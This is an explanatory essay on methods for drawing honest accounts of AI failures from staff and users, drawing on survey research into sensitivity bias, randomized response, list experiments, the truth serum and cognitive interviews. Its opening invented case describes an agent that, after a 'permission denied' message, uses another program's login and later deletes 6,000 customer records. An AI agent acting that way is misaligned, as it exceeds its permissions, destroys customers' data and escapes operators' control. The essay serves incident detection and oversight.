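# Eliciting honest accounts of AI risks and failures from the people who build, operate and use the systems

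## Why people's accounts of AI systems go wrong

Elicitation means getting information or a judgement from a person by a planned method of asking, as police officers do with witnesses and pollsters do with voters. In AI safety, it means questioning the people who build, operate and use AI systems about the failures they have seen and the risks they expect. Developers test their systems and keep logs of what the systems do, but tests cover only what their designers thought to try, and logs contain only what someone set the software to record. People often know about problems that tests and logs miss. They may have seen a system misbehave in a way that nobody had tested for, or they may have skipped a check without any log showing it.

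Asking people what they know about an AI system is not enough to get a true account. The account can be lost at several points between the event and the person who has to act on it, and a method that helps at one point may not help at another.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI company supplies a travel firm with an agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. The firm uses the agent to tidy its customer database. One Thursday night, while merging duplicate entries, the agent deletes the records of 6,000 real customers.

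Four people each know part of the story behind the deletion. Five weeks before it, an engineer at the AI company saw the agent get a "permission denied" message in a test run and continue with another program's login. She tightened the agent's instructions, the behaviour stopped, and she wrote nothing down. An operator on the travel firm's night shift approved the agent's request to "consolidate" some records, one of about sixty requests he approved that night. A manager at the AI company knows that the release went out a week early, without the usual review of what the agent could access. Two days before the deletion, a user who was a customer of the travel firm asked the agent about her booking, and it told her that no such customer existed. She assumed she had mistyped her name.

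Together, the four accounts nearly explain the deletion. The AI company now starts asking questions, and it could miss the explanation in five ways.

*The person never knew.* The operator's screen showed a one-line summary of each request, so he couldn't tell which login the agent was using. The user didn't know the agent could delete anything. Even a skilled interviewer can't get facts from people who never had them. The company can ask somebody else, or it can ask for a judgement instead of a fact. For example, the engineer doesn't know whether the agent would take another program's login again, but her guess is probably better than most people's.

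*The person does not remember.* The operator saw the request that mattered for a second or two, among sixty others. A month later he cannot say what it looked like or whether it struck him as odd.

*The person misunderstands the question.* An AI company sends its staff a form that asks, "Have you recently observed a safety incident involving an agent?" An engineer takes "safety incident" to mean harm to a person and "recently" to mean this month, so she ticks "no" in good faith.

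*The person is unwilling to say.* The manager remembers the missing review and understands the question on the form, but he writes that the release followed the usual process.

*Someone reports the problem, but the account changes as it moves up the organization.* Suppose the engineer does tell her team lead that the agent took a login nobody had given it, and that she expects it to do so again under different instructions. In the weekly note, the lead writes "credential-handling issue in testing, mitigated". Whoever writes the department's monthly summary shortens this to "one access configuration issue, closed". Both writers could defend their wording, but the executive who reads the summary has no reason to hold back a release. These losses compound. If each person who passes on a warning has an 80% chance of preserving its point, independently of the others, only about half of all warnings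 survive three such steps (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Research on questionnaires covers the middle of this chain better than its ends. *What do you think it means?* (Patel-Syed, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a paper on questionnaires for health services, uses a standard model in which a respondent understands the question, retrieves something from memory, forms a judgement and then responds. The model covers only the steps from question to answer, so it leaves out any fact that never reached the respondent, as well as the team lead's rewording.

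### Social desirability bias and its three motives

The manager's answer is an example of what survey researchers call social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review by four economists, defines it as the systematic gap between a person's true answer and the answer they give when they expect someone to compare it with a perceived social norm. The norm is the answer the respondent believes a typical member of their group thinks one ought to give.

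A hypothetical survey asks the engineer how worried she is about the agent's next release, on a scale from 0 to 10. Her true answer is 7, but she believes her colleagues think a sensible engineer ought to say 3. She dislikes both going against that norm and misreporting her view, so she answers 5, a bias of two points.

The norm in this definition is the norm as the respondent perceives it, and she may be mistaken. Perhaps her colleagues are all privately at 7 too, each believing the others are calmer than they are. Bursztyn and colleagues call such shared misreadings "pluralistic ignorance". The definition also allows the bias to run in either direction. On a safety team where worry is seen as a sign of seriousness, someone whose true answer is 3 might well write 5. Correcting a staff survey for this bias therefore requires first finding out which answer the staff think they ought to give.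 Because the errors lean the same way, surveying more people will not average them out.

Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives, and it isn't hard to find each of them in an AI company.

The most obvious reason people give inaccurate accounts is that an honest one could hurt them financially. An engineer might hold shares in her company that she cannot sell yet, and an answer that delays the release could make them worth less. She could also lose her job if someone traces the answer to her.

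She may also worry about how others will see her. If she described the test run, the six colleagues she eats lunch with, who worked weekends to finish the agent, would look careless. Even if she has no money at stake, she may not want to be the one who let the team down.

Self-image is harder to address, because it can distort an account even when nobody else will see it. Suppose the engineer joined the company because she believes careful people should build this technology. "I saw it misbehave and let it go" fits badly with that belief, even on a form that nobody will read. Bursztyn and colleagues connect this motive with selective attention and selective recall, so it can affect what she notices and remembers as well as what she reports. After a few months she may honestly remember the test run as a glitch in the test software.

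Definitions of social desirability bias vary. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) treats it as one part of a wider "sensitivity bias". The paper classes fear of an employer or a government separately, because a frightened respondent is thinking about what is safe, not what people approve of. A broader sense that covers both is more convenient for studying companies, because an employee can lose both a bonus and a friendship over the same admission.

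Blair and colleagues' account is also useful because it specifies when the bias arises. On their theory, respondents must have somebody in mind, believe that person could work out their answer, have an idea of which answer that person would prefer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. The manager meets all four conditions: he is thinking of the chief executive, his name is on the form, he knows what the chief executive hopes to read, and he wants a promotion. If any one of these were missing, he should answer truthfully. But Blair and colleagues also allow the "somebody" to be the respondent, and privacy does little to reduce bias that comes from self-image because people can't hide their answers from themselves.

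### Lies, mistakes, silence and guesswork

Several other things look like social desirability bias from the outside.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The manager's answer is both a lie and a case of the bias. An employee who invents a failure to damage a rival team is lying without showing the bias, because the lie doesn't follow a norm. The bias can also occur without a lie. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) describes respondents as editing what they report to avoid embarrassment. Such editing can be as slight as choosing a softer word, and Blair and colleagues add that the process may be unconscious.

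Sincere errors are not normally biased towards answers that make people look good. If the operator wrongly dates the deletion to Wednesday, for example, that date makes them look no better. But forgetting and wanting to look good can both lead someone to answer "no" to a question such as "Did you ever approve a request without reading it?" One way to distinguish them is to ask about creditable acts as well, such as filing the weekly safety check. People who merely forget will leave out some of the checks as well as some of the lapses, whereas people who want to look good will leave out the lapses and claim checks they never did.

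When people stay silent, there is no answer to compare with the truth. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) uses the word "silence" for withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from someone higher up at work. Sometimes people do this for the reasons above; Blair and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a form of sensitivity bias when answering at all feels risky. Often, though, nobody asked, or the employee saw no point in speaking up. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan have also studied how employees may stay silent because they feel they have little power compared with others at work. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, has summarised that research for general readers.

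People's guesses about what a questioner wants can push their answers in the opposite direction from the norm. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth describe the basic worry about experiments on people, which is that participants try to infer what the experimenter wants and then act accordingly. An outside safety reviewer has the same problem. The engineer's team would like her to play the test run down, but the reviewer is clearly looking for failures, so she may make it sound more dramatic than it was. She could therefore understate what happened in a staff survey and exaggerate it in an interview.

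### Anonymity and confidentiality

When people are unwilling to give an honest account, researchers usually promise them either anonymity or confidentiality. An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the researcher, can link it to the person who gave it, and confidential if somebody can make the link but promises not to disclose it. People often confuse the two terms. Even Bursztyn and colleagues include telling respondents that their answers will remain confidential among anonymity guarantees.

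CMC's *Anonymous vs. Confidential*, guidance for researchers at Claremont McKenna College in California, says that a study is not anonymous if it gives each participant a code linked to their identity. Anything a researcher collects face to face can only be confidential, because the researcher knows who took part. By that standard, a staff survey that sends each employee a personal link is confidential at best, even if the company calls it anonymous.

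Leaving out names may not be enough either. CMC gives the hypothetical example of an online survey of its own professors in which sex, age, ethnicity and department together identify a woman who thought she was anonymous. AI companies have many small specialist teams, so two or three harmless-looking questions about role and length of service could identify someone there too. Sometimes the answer itself identifies its author, for example by describing a test that only one engineer ran.

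Anonymity can weaken the first two motives, fear of material loss and concern for how others see them, but only if respondents believe they are anonymous. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that respondents can regard guarantees of anonymity as "cheap talk", and that overemphasizing them may alert people to how sensitive a question is. Anonymity also prevents the company from asking a respondent follow-up questions, such as which login the agent took.

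### Two methods with the same name

Promising privacy does not help when an operator has forgotten what happened or an engineer has misread the form. There are separate methods for these two problems, but both are called "cognitive interviewing".

The cognitive interview is a way of questioning witnesses that uses memory techniques to recover more detail about an event. Geiselman and Fisher's *Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime* (1985) explains that police cases often depend on eyewitness reports that are incomplete and partly wrong, and that investigators have little guidance on helping witnesses remember more. According to *What is the Cognitive Interview?*, a short guide from CREST, a British centre for security research, the method suits any debrief that seeks detailed information, provided the interviewee is cooperative. It might therefore help the operator, but it was not meant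 for the manager.

The other method, more clearly called cognitive question testing, checks a survey's questions before it goes out. A few people from the target group answer the draft while thinking aloud, or an interviewer stops them to ask what they took a term to mean and why they hesitated. Patel-Syed and colleagues estimate that this takes perhaps five to ten interviews of 15 to 30 minutes. As an example of a bad question, they ask on how many days the respondent has "recently" attended training on "evidence-based practice". They fix it by specifying the past month and a particular kind of workshop.

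The AI company's form would also benefit from more specific questions. The engineer would have answered "yes" to "Since 1 March, have you seen an agent use a login that nobody had given it?" But a question that specific would have missed every failure that didn't involve logins.

### Ground truth, and where to find it

To know whether any of these methods works, someone has to check the answers against ground truth, meaning a record independent of the respondent, such as a log or a register. Bursztyn and colleagues insist on having ground truth for each individual, and a small calculation shows why.

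Say 40 of a company's 200 engineers have seen an agent exceed its permissions. In a survey, 10 of the 40 deny it. That is a false negative rate of 25%, the share of deniers among people who did or saw the thing in question. Of the other 160, 10 misread the question and say "yes", a false positive rate of about 6%. In general:

measured share = true share × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

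Here the survey finds 30 + 10 = 40 engineers, or 20%, which is exactly right. A company that compared only the totals would conclude that its staff were honest, even though a quarter of the witnesses did not report what they saw. For the same reason, a new method of asking that produces more admissions may be drawing out more true ones, or may only be confusing more people.

Checking a person's answer against a log requires knowing whose answer it is, so the answer can't be anonymous. Logs are also limited, since they can show that the operator clicked "approve" at 2.14 a.m. but not whether he read the request. No outside record exists of the engineer's worry about the next release, and her forecast can be checked only after the event. Blair and colleagues note that calling an answer biased assumes the respondent has a single true answer in mind. An engineer who has never thought about whether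 the agent is safe may not have one, but she will probably still choose one of the options.

Companies most need people's accounts where they have no records, but researchers can test methods of asking only where records exist to check the answers against. Much of the best evidence on how to ask therefore comes from outside AI, from experiments on sensitive questions, memory and expert forecasts. It makes sense to start with that evidence and then look at what AI companies, outside reviewers and investigators do, mostly without ground truth to check the answers against.

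| Kind of evidence | Points of loss it bears on | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on asking sensitive questions | Unwilling to say | How to ask the manager about the missing review |
| Experiments on helping people remember | Does not remember | How to help the operator recall one request among sixty |
| Structured methods for eliciting expert probabilities | Never knew | How to turn the engineer's hunch about a repeat into a usable number |
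| Staff surveys in AI companies | Misunderstands; unwilling to say | Whether the engineer and the manager can answer the form accurately and safely |
| Outside reviewers who question staff | Unwilling to say; altered on the way up | Whether a reviewer can hear the engineer directly, without the monthly summary in between |
| Interviews in incident reviews | Never knew; does not remember; altered on the way up | How to fit four partial accounts together |
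| Confidential reporting and protection from reprisal | Unwilling to say; altered on the way up | Whether the engineer has a safe route past her team lead |
| Accounts from users and front-line operators | Never knew | How the company could have learned of the missing booking two days early |

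## Experiments on asking sensitive questions

Survey researchers test ways of asking sensitive questions on topics where records already exist, so that they can compare the answers with the records. They can ask convicted offenders whether they have ever been convicted, or ask business owners about their taxes and then look the firms up in the tax register. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies of this kind.

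### How often people deny things

If social desirability bias affects people's answers, we should expect many false negatives, where people deny an embarrassing act they committed, and few false positives, where they confess to one they didn't.

The records mostly support this, and the worst case in daily life comes from Uganda. In *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) linked the registers of two tax authorities, located small and medium-sized firms in Kampala and surveyed 3,383 of them in two rounds. According to the records, 43% of the firms had evaded tax, but only 9% said so when an interviewer asked directly. Among the firms that had evaded tax according to the records, 85% did not admit it (the false negative rate). Ignorance probably explains little of this, because in 87% of cases the interviewer spoke to the person who knew most about the firm's taxes.

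Bursztyn and colleagues give both error rates for several other direct questions:

| What the survey asked about | Did it but denied it | Did not do it but said they had |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking during pregnancy | 18% | 1% |
| Not voting, Norway, 1969–2021 | 26% | 1% |
| Cheating in an online dice game | 29% | 1% |
| Smoking, female soldiers | 33% | 2% |
| Tax evasion, Ugandan firms | 85% | 5% |
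| Cheating in an online prediction game | 90% | 0% |

An AI company can't take a typical false negative rate from this table and use it to correct its own survey, because the rates vary too much. Höglinger and Jann ran both cheating games online, yet 29% of the cheats denied cheating in one game and 90% in the other. If 10% of a company's engineers admitted to hiding a failure, and nobody confessed falsely, the true share would be about 12% using the false negative rate for smoking in pregnancy, but about 67% using the rate for Ugandan tax.

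Some admissions can be false even when the false positive rate, shown in the right-hand column, is low. In Uganda, about three in ten of the firms that admitted evading tax had not done so, according to the records. Only 5% of honest firms wrongly admitted evasion, but they made up a large share of the admissions because honest firms outnumbered evaders and evaders rarely confessed.

### Gentler ways of asking directly

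Several techniques keep the direct question and change its surroundings. They are cheap, and none of them needs a coin or a formula.

In *self-completion*, the respondent fills in a form alone instead of answering an interviewer. This should help if part of the pressure to look good comes from talking to another person. After Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form and checked their answers against the register of voters. On the telephone, 4.2% claimed a vote they had not cast, against 2.8% on the web. The share who wrongly said they had not voted was 0.3% in both groups, so the web form reduced lying without adding confusion. The gain is small, but the evidence is about as clean as it gets in this field. A comparison among people who had committed social security fraud found the opposite pattern: 25% admitted it face to face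 and 19% on a computer. But only 47 people used the computer, too few to conclude much. Most companies already send their staff surveys as web forms, so they have this benefit, but they would lose it if a manager asked the same questions in a meeting.

*Promises of anonymity.* People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when a survey promises anonymity, but Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence as limited. Respondents also have reason to doubt such promises. A five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Worker numbers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where many researchers recruit respondents, looked anonymous until researchers showed that they could lead to a person's identity. Engineers who build data systems are likely to think of these risks themselves.

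*Forgiving wording* opens a question with a remark that makes the embarrassing answer seem ordinary. An AI company might write: "Teams under deadline pressure sometimes release before every review is finished. How often has yours done so in the past six months?" This is one of the few techniques aimed at self-image, and it assumes that people are more candid when a question protects their self-esteem. The evidence is mixed. Face-saving answer options made reports of voting modestly more accurate in one experiment, and supportive wording raised reports of taboo sexual behaviour in another. A third experiment, on four topics including drunk driving and cheating on a partner, found no consistent effect. The opening remark can also alert people that a sensitive question is coming, or suggest that the surveyor wants a confession. Bursztyn and colleagues advise keeping the remark under 25 words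 and leaving out moral adjectives such as "responsible".

*Asking about colleagues.* The company asks an operator how many people on his shift approve requests unread, rather than whether he does, so he can answer without accusing himself. The technique works if he knows what his colleagues do, or if he guesses by assuming that they behave as he does. Questions about friends' voting plans have predicted elections better than questions about people's own plans, and asking about others often yields higher figures for sensitive traits. Yier Ling and Alex Imas have applied the idea to people who hide their use of AI. But there is little ground truth to check such answers against, and colleagues can be wrong about each other in the same direction, like the engineers in the earlier example who each think the others are calmer than they are.

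The wording of such questions can change the answers considerably. In Markhof and colleagues' second round, the average belief about other firms differed by 8.9 percentage points between versions of the question. Asking about colleagues can also count the same event several times, especially in a close-knit company. If one engineer switched off a safety check and seven teammates heard about it, "Do you know a colleague who has switched off a safety check?" gets at least seven yeses. The answers can help a company learn whether something happened, but they are misleading about how often.

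### List experiments

More elaborate techniques let people answer a sensitive question truthfully without revealing their individual answers. In a list experiment, a company splits its engineers at random into two groups. One group gets three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last Friday". The other gets the same three plus a sensitive one: "I have seen an agent use a login that nobody had given it, and did not report it." Everyone reports only *how many* of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.4 for the short list and 1.6 for the long one, an estimated 20% of engineers (the difference of 0.2) have seen the problem and not reported it.

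The estimate is accurate only if adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones, and if people count honestly and correctly. An engineer who answers "four" out of four reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her, so designers choose harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person. They also keep lists to three to five items, because people miscount longer ones. The method doesn't help with people who are too ashamed to count the sensitive statement even privately.

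List experiments tend to produce more admissions than direct questions, and for a long time researchers took this as a sign of success. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked the method against individual records, and it performed badly in both. In one of them, Kuhn and Vivyan studied the 2017 British election, in which 13% of their respondents had not voted. The list experiment was considerably worse than the direct question at separating voters from non-voters. It missed 43% of the non-voters, compared with 27% for the direct question, and counted 8% of the voters as non-voters, compared with 2%. Its overall estimate of 14% was still slightly closer to the true figure than the direct question's 10%, because its two errors happened to cancel. Kuhn and Vivyan's evidence suggests that people wrote down a number that seemed reasonable without working through the list.

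Companies with no records can still run a partial check by using two lists with the same sensitive statement but different harmless ones, and seeing whether they give the same estimate. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a test of this kind by Chuang, Dupas, Huillery and Seban, and treats the results as further reason for pessimism about indirect methods. Passing the test doesn't prove the estimate is accurate, since Markhof and colleagues found that standard checks of this sort did not reliably catch the errors in their data.

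### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomized response in 1965. In a common version, each engineer privately flips a coin. On heads she answers the sensitive question truthfully, and on tails she says "yes" whatever the truth is. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell which kind it is, but the company can still work out the total:

estimated share = (share saying "yes" − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

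At the company with 200 engineers, 40 have seen an agent exceed its permissions. About 100 engineers get tails and say "yes". Of the 100 or so who get heads, about 20 are witnesses and also say "yes". That makes about 120 "yes" answers, or 60%, from which the formula gives 20%, the true share of witnesses.

The randomized response technique gives correct estimates as long as everybody follows the rules, and often they don't. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found that their respondents did not follow the procedure properly, and questioned whether it had ever worked as intended. Engineers' comfort with probability may not solve this, because people can understand the procedure without trusting it. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, more than 79% of respondents said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the technique to keep them completely anonymous.

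*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that help explain the distrust. They found that people worry about innocent answers being mistaken for admissions. Suppose an engineer who has seen nothing wrong gets tails, so the rules require her to answer "yes" to "Have you hidden a failure?" She writes "no" because whoever reads the form may not remember the coin. She could have answered a direct question truthfully without this worry, so the technique meant to protect her has given her a reason to break its rules.

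Such refusals can greatly lower the estimate. If a quarter of the engineers who get tails refuse to say "yes", the company counts 95 yeses instead of 120, and the formula estimates that *minus* 5% of the staff have seen a problem. In one of John and colleagues' experiments, 23% of participants had lied about where they were, but a direct question gave an estimate of 19% and randomized response gave −26%. The effect disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way, which fits their explanation. A small change to the procedure, designed to ease the worry about misreading, reduced the problem.

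Some results are better. Among people who had committed social security fraud, 43% admitted it under one version of randomized response and 49% under another, compared with 25% in a face-to-face interview. But everyone in that sample was guilty, so false positives were impossible and even a confused or careless "yes" counted as correct. In another sample, made up entirely of convicted offenders, 60% admitted their convictions under randomized response and 58% did when asked directly.

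The best evidence for the method comes from Mississippi, where Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked people how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, 65% of the sample had voted "no", but only 40% said so when asked directly. The coin method gave an estimate much closer to the true figure. However, the researchers compared totals, not each person's answer with that person's vote, so they couldn't have detected errors that cancelled out, like those in Britain.

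A newer variant, the crosswise model, asks two yes/no questions together, one sensitive and one harmless, and respondents say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Neither response looks like a confession, which should ease the worry that John and colleagues found. But the model can produce false positives, as Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) showed in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. In the prediction game mentioned earlier, one version of randomized response cut the false negative rate from 90% to 72% but raised the false positive rate from 0% to 11%.

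### Why more admissions can mean more errors

Without records to check answers against, researchers have usually judged a technique by how many people admit to the behaviour under it. They assume that nobody would falsely admit to something shameful, so more admissions must mean more truthful answers. This is plausible for a direct question, but much less so for a method that asks people to count statements or answer according to a coin toss. People who lose track of the instructions may answer more or less at random, and if the true rate is low, random answers raise the estimate.

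Markhof and colleagues could test this, because they had each firm's tax record. They split the firms into evaders and honest firms and applied each method to the two groups separately. A perfect method would find 100% evasion in one group and 0% in the other. From the error rates that Bursztyn and colleagues report for the Ugandan study, the results work out as follows:

| Method | Estimate among evaders | Estimate among honest firms | Estimate overall | Share classified correctly |
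|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 100% | 0% | 43% | 100% |
| Direct question | 15% | 5% | 9% | 60% |
| List experiment | 25% | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| Randomized response | 35% | 27% | 30% | 57% |

Randomized response more than tripled the number of admissions and gave the overall estimate closest to the truth, but admissions rose by about as much among the honest firms as among the evaders. The gap between the two groups, the only part of the result that helps identify evaders, was 10 points for the direct question, 9 for the list and 8 for randomized response. Classifying every firm as honest, without surveying any of them, would have been correct 57% of the time.

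Complexity seems to cause many of the errors. In follow-up experiments, Markhof and colleagues found that making a question slightly more complicated greatly increased errors, and that interviewers differed in how diligently they applied the methods. Staff at an AI company would probably make fewer mistakes with a coin than busy shopkeepers answering a stranger. Their false positive rate might be lower than 27%, though nobody has measured it. Even if they made fewer mistakes, they could still fear that a "yes" would be misread.

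Bursztyn and colleagues still suggest randomized response for very sensitive or legally risky questions if respondents can understand complex instructions, but the results in their own tables make it hard to be confident in that advice. Chassang and Zehnder, in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, are more pessimistic about workplaces. Their theory predicts that randomized response is no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation, although noise added by the survey itself can help.

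### The small-company problem

Suppose that everyone does follow the rules. Randomized response still has a cost, which falls hardest on small organizations. The coin replaces about half of the answers with noise, and noise averages out only in large groups. The usual measure of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from chance alone. With a true rate of 20%, 60% of respondents should say "yes" under the coin method, and for *n* respondents:

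standard error with the coin = 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

standard error of a direct question = √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ n)

| Respondents | Direct question | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 points | 24 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 5 points |

In a company with 400 staff, the coin method's error of 5 points is tolerable. With 16 staff, an estimate of 20% plus or minus 24 points is close to worthless. Each additional "yes" among the 16 raises the estimate by 12.5 points, so nine yeses would give 12.5%, ten would give 25%, and seven would give a negative number. The coin method needs six times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise.

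The coin method compares even less well with direct questioning when a company surveys its whole staff. The 10-point error for the direct question assumes that the 16 people are a sample from a larger group. If they are the whole staff and all answer honestly, a direct count has no sampling error, while the coins alone still add an error of about 22 points. A list experiment has a larger error because it splits the 16 people into two groups of eight. If the number of harmless statements true of each person has a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 42 points.

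A company could add less noise, for instance by having people roll a die and say "yes" automatically only on a six. The standard error for 16 people then falls to 14 points, but people are less protected. Someone who says "yes" has about a 33% chance of being a real case under the coin method and a 60% chance under the die method. Quatember (2018), in *A discussion of the two different aspects of privacy protection*, points out that the protection a design actually gives reduces precision, whereas people's willingness to cooperate depends on the protection they *think* it gives. A company may therefore lose most of its precision by using the coin and find that the staff don't feel any safer.

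### Paying for truth that nobody can check

At best, these devices remove a reason to lie without giving people a reason to be honest. Payment could provide one, and it is easy to arrange when the surveyor can look up the right answer. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT described a method he called the Bayesian truth serum, which uses payment to encourage honesty when nobody can look up the answer.

Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The respondent's score has two parts:

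score = ln(x ÷ ȳ) + α × Σ xⱼ × ln(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent, and ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for that answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. The second part measures how far the respondent's own prediction yⱼ was from the actual share xⱼ, added up over every possible answer j. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets how much this part counts.

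Suppose a company asks its engineers whether they have withheld a safety concern in the past year, and 30% say yes. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that α is 1 and that everyone predicted 15% would say yes.

- An engineer who says "yes" gets ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69 for her answer.
- An engineer who says "no" gets ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19.
- Both lose 0.07 for having predicted 15% instead of 30%.

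The totals are 0.62 for "yes" and −0.27 for "no" (after rounding).

Once the results are in, this works as a bonus for confessing, but the incentive to be truthful comes from what people expect *before* they see the results. It depends on people treating their own case as evidence about others. Suppose the engineers believe that the share who withhold concerns is either 10% or 40%, with equal chances. By Bayes' rule, an engineer who has withheld a concern should now give 40% a probability of 80%, so she expects an overall share of 34%. A colleague who has withheld nothing expects 22%. The average prediction will include both kinds of people, so she should expect it to be about 26%. Since she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, "yes" is her best answer. Her colleague expects 78% to say "no" and the average prediction for "no" to be about 75%, so "no" is his best answer. Each of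 them does best by telling the truth, as long as they think that everyone else will.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tests whether this works on real people. Participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, but a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and participants whose pay depended on their scores claimed fewer of them. But no one's job depended on these answers. In Uganda, where telling the truth could have consequences, the truth serum raised the estimate of tax evasion from 9% to 10%, and it classified 58% of firms correctly, slightly fewer than the direct question's 60%. After reviewing many mechanisms of this type, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

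### What psychologists admitted

The best-known use of the truth serum to study professional misconduct is a 2012 survey of research psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec. It is probably the study in this literature most similar to a staff survey at an AI company, since it asked highly educated people about shortcuts in their own technical work.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 of them, or 36%, responded anonymously. The survey asked about ten questionable practices, from leaving out some results to inventing data. For each one, respondents said whether they had ever done it, estimated what percentage of other psychologists had, and estimated what percentage of those who had would admit it. Because nobody could be paid individually without giving up anonymity, the researchers promised a donation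 to a charity of the respondent's choice. They told a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were by Prelec's scoring, and linked to his article instead of explaining the formula. They told the control group only that there would be a donation.

| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they had measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
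| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive raised admissions most for practices that respondents found hard to defend, as expected if people had been hiding those. Only two of the ten differences, for stopping early and for "predicted" findings, passed the researchers' own statistical threshold. The near-tripling for falsified data is based on a handful of people. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the effect came from the scoring or from the plain request to be truthful that accompanied it. They had no records to check the answers against, so they had to assume that more admissions meant more truth. That assumption is safer here than in Uganda, because the psychologists answered an ordinary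 yes/no question, without a coin-toss procedure they could get wrong.

Even in the control group, which had no special scoring, 91% of those who finished the survey admitted to at least one practice, perhaps partly because they saw little to be ashamed of. People who admitted a practice rated it on average between "possibly" defensible and defensible, but ratings were low in a later survey that asked about the practices in general. An AI company might similarly find that staff readily admit to "shipping with a review still open" but hardly ever to "bypassing safety review", even when both phrases describe the same event.

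The answer options also affected how much people admitted. In a smaller study of 133 people at a conference, the same researchers asked about 25 practices. People who could answer only "yes" or "no" admitted to 3.8 of them on average, while those who could choose between "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" and "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Presumably many people who had done something once didn't think it merited a "yes". A company can offer the same frequency options at no cost, and they are useful for asking about AI failures because even a single failure may matter.

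The researchers also used the estimates about other people to calculate how common each practice was. For example, if 10% of engineers admit to hiding a failure, and engineers think that only a quarter of those who hid one would admit it, the implied share who hid one is 10% ÷ 0.25 = 40%. John, Loewenstein and Prelec averaged three such figures for each practice and arrived at 9% for falsifying data, compared with the 1.7% who admitted it. Most of that 9% comes from psychologists' suspicions about each other, which may or may not be accurate.

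### Where colleagues talk

The truth serum also has a problem in small companies. Prelec's proof applies to very large groups, in which no single answer noticeably changes the share of people giving each answer. In a group of 16, one person's answer changes that share by about 6 percentage points.

Conversation between colleagues causes two further problems for this method. *Collective Revelation* explains that results of this type assume that chance determines each person's view independently of everyone else's, and colleagues who talk to each other break this assumption. If everybody has already heard who withheld a concern, they will all correctly predict the share of "yes" answers, so "yes" will be exactly as common as expected and an honest "yes" will earn no bonus. Colleagues can also agree on their answers. When α is 1, the whole group's scores always add up to zero, so a team that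 agrees to deny everything can keep its secret and still get the same total score as a team that tells the truth.

Rare events are harder still. Suppose the engineer who alone saw the agent use another program's login works in a company of 16. She knows that nobody else was there, so she can't infer from her own case how many others will say "yes". If she answers truthfully, one answer in 16, about 6%, is a "yes". If her colleagues predicted 10%, her answer is surprisingly *rare*, and the formula gives her −0.47. A "no" would have scored about 0.11.

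## Experiments on helping people remember an incident

The techniques for sensitive questions are meant for people who know the answer but would rather not give it. The travel firm's night operator is willing to help, but after a month he can't say what the fatal request looked like. The engineer remembers her test run, but after five weeks she has lost much of the detail. An interviewer has to help both of them remember without adding anything to their memories.

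Psychologists have mostly studied this problem with eyewitnesses to crime. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a film of a theft, and researchers then interview some of them with a new method and the rest with an ordinary one. Because the researchers know what the film shows, they can mark every detail in every account as right or wrong.

### The steps of the cognitive interview

The best-known method is the cognitive interview. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* recounts that Geiselman and colleagues began with four memory techniques: reporting everything, mentally returning to the scene, recalling events in a different order and recalling them from a different viewpoint. Fisher and Geiselman later added techniques for the social side of the interview, which in practice come first.

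The interviewer starts by building rapport and handing control to the witness. He might tell the engineer that she was there and he wasn't, so she should do most of the talking. Anxiety takes attention away from remembering, and a witness who expects a quiz tends to give short answers and wait for the next question. Rapport may offer some protection against leading questions. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026), in *Enhancing police interviews*, randomly assigned 198 adults to different kinds of online interview. Those given verbal instructions were more confident when answering leading questions than those in the rapport group. Cooke and Wheatcroft also recommend a stronger warning against making up details.

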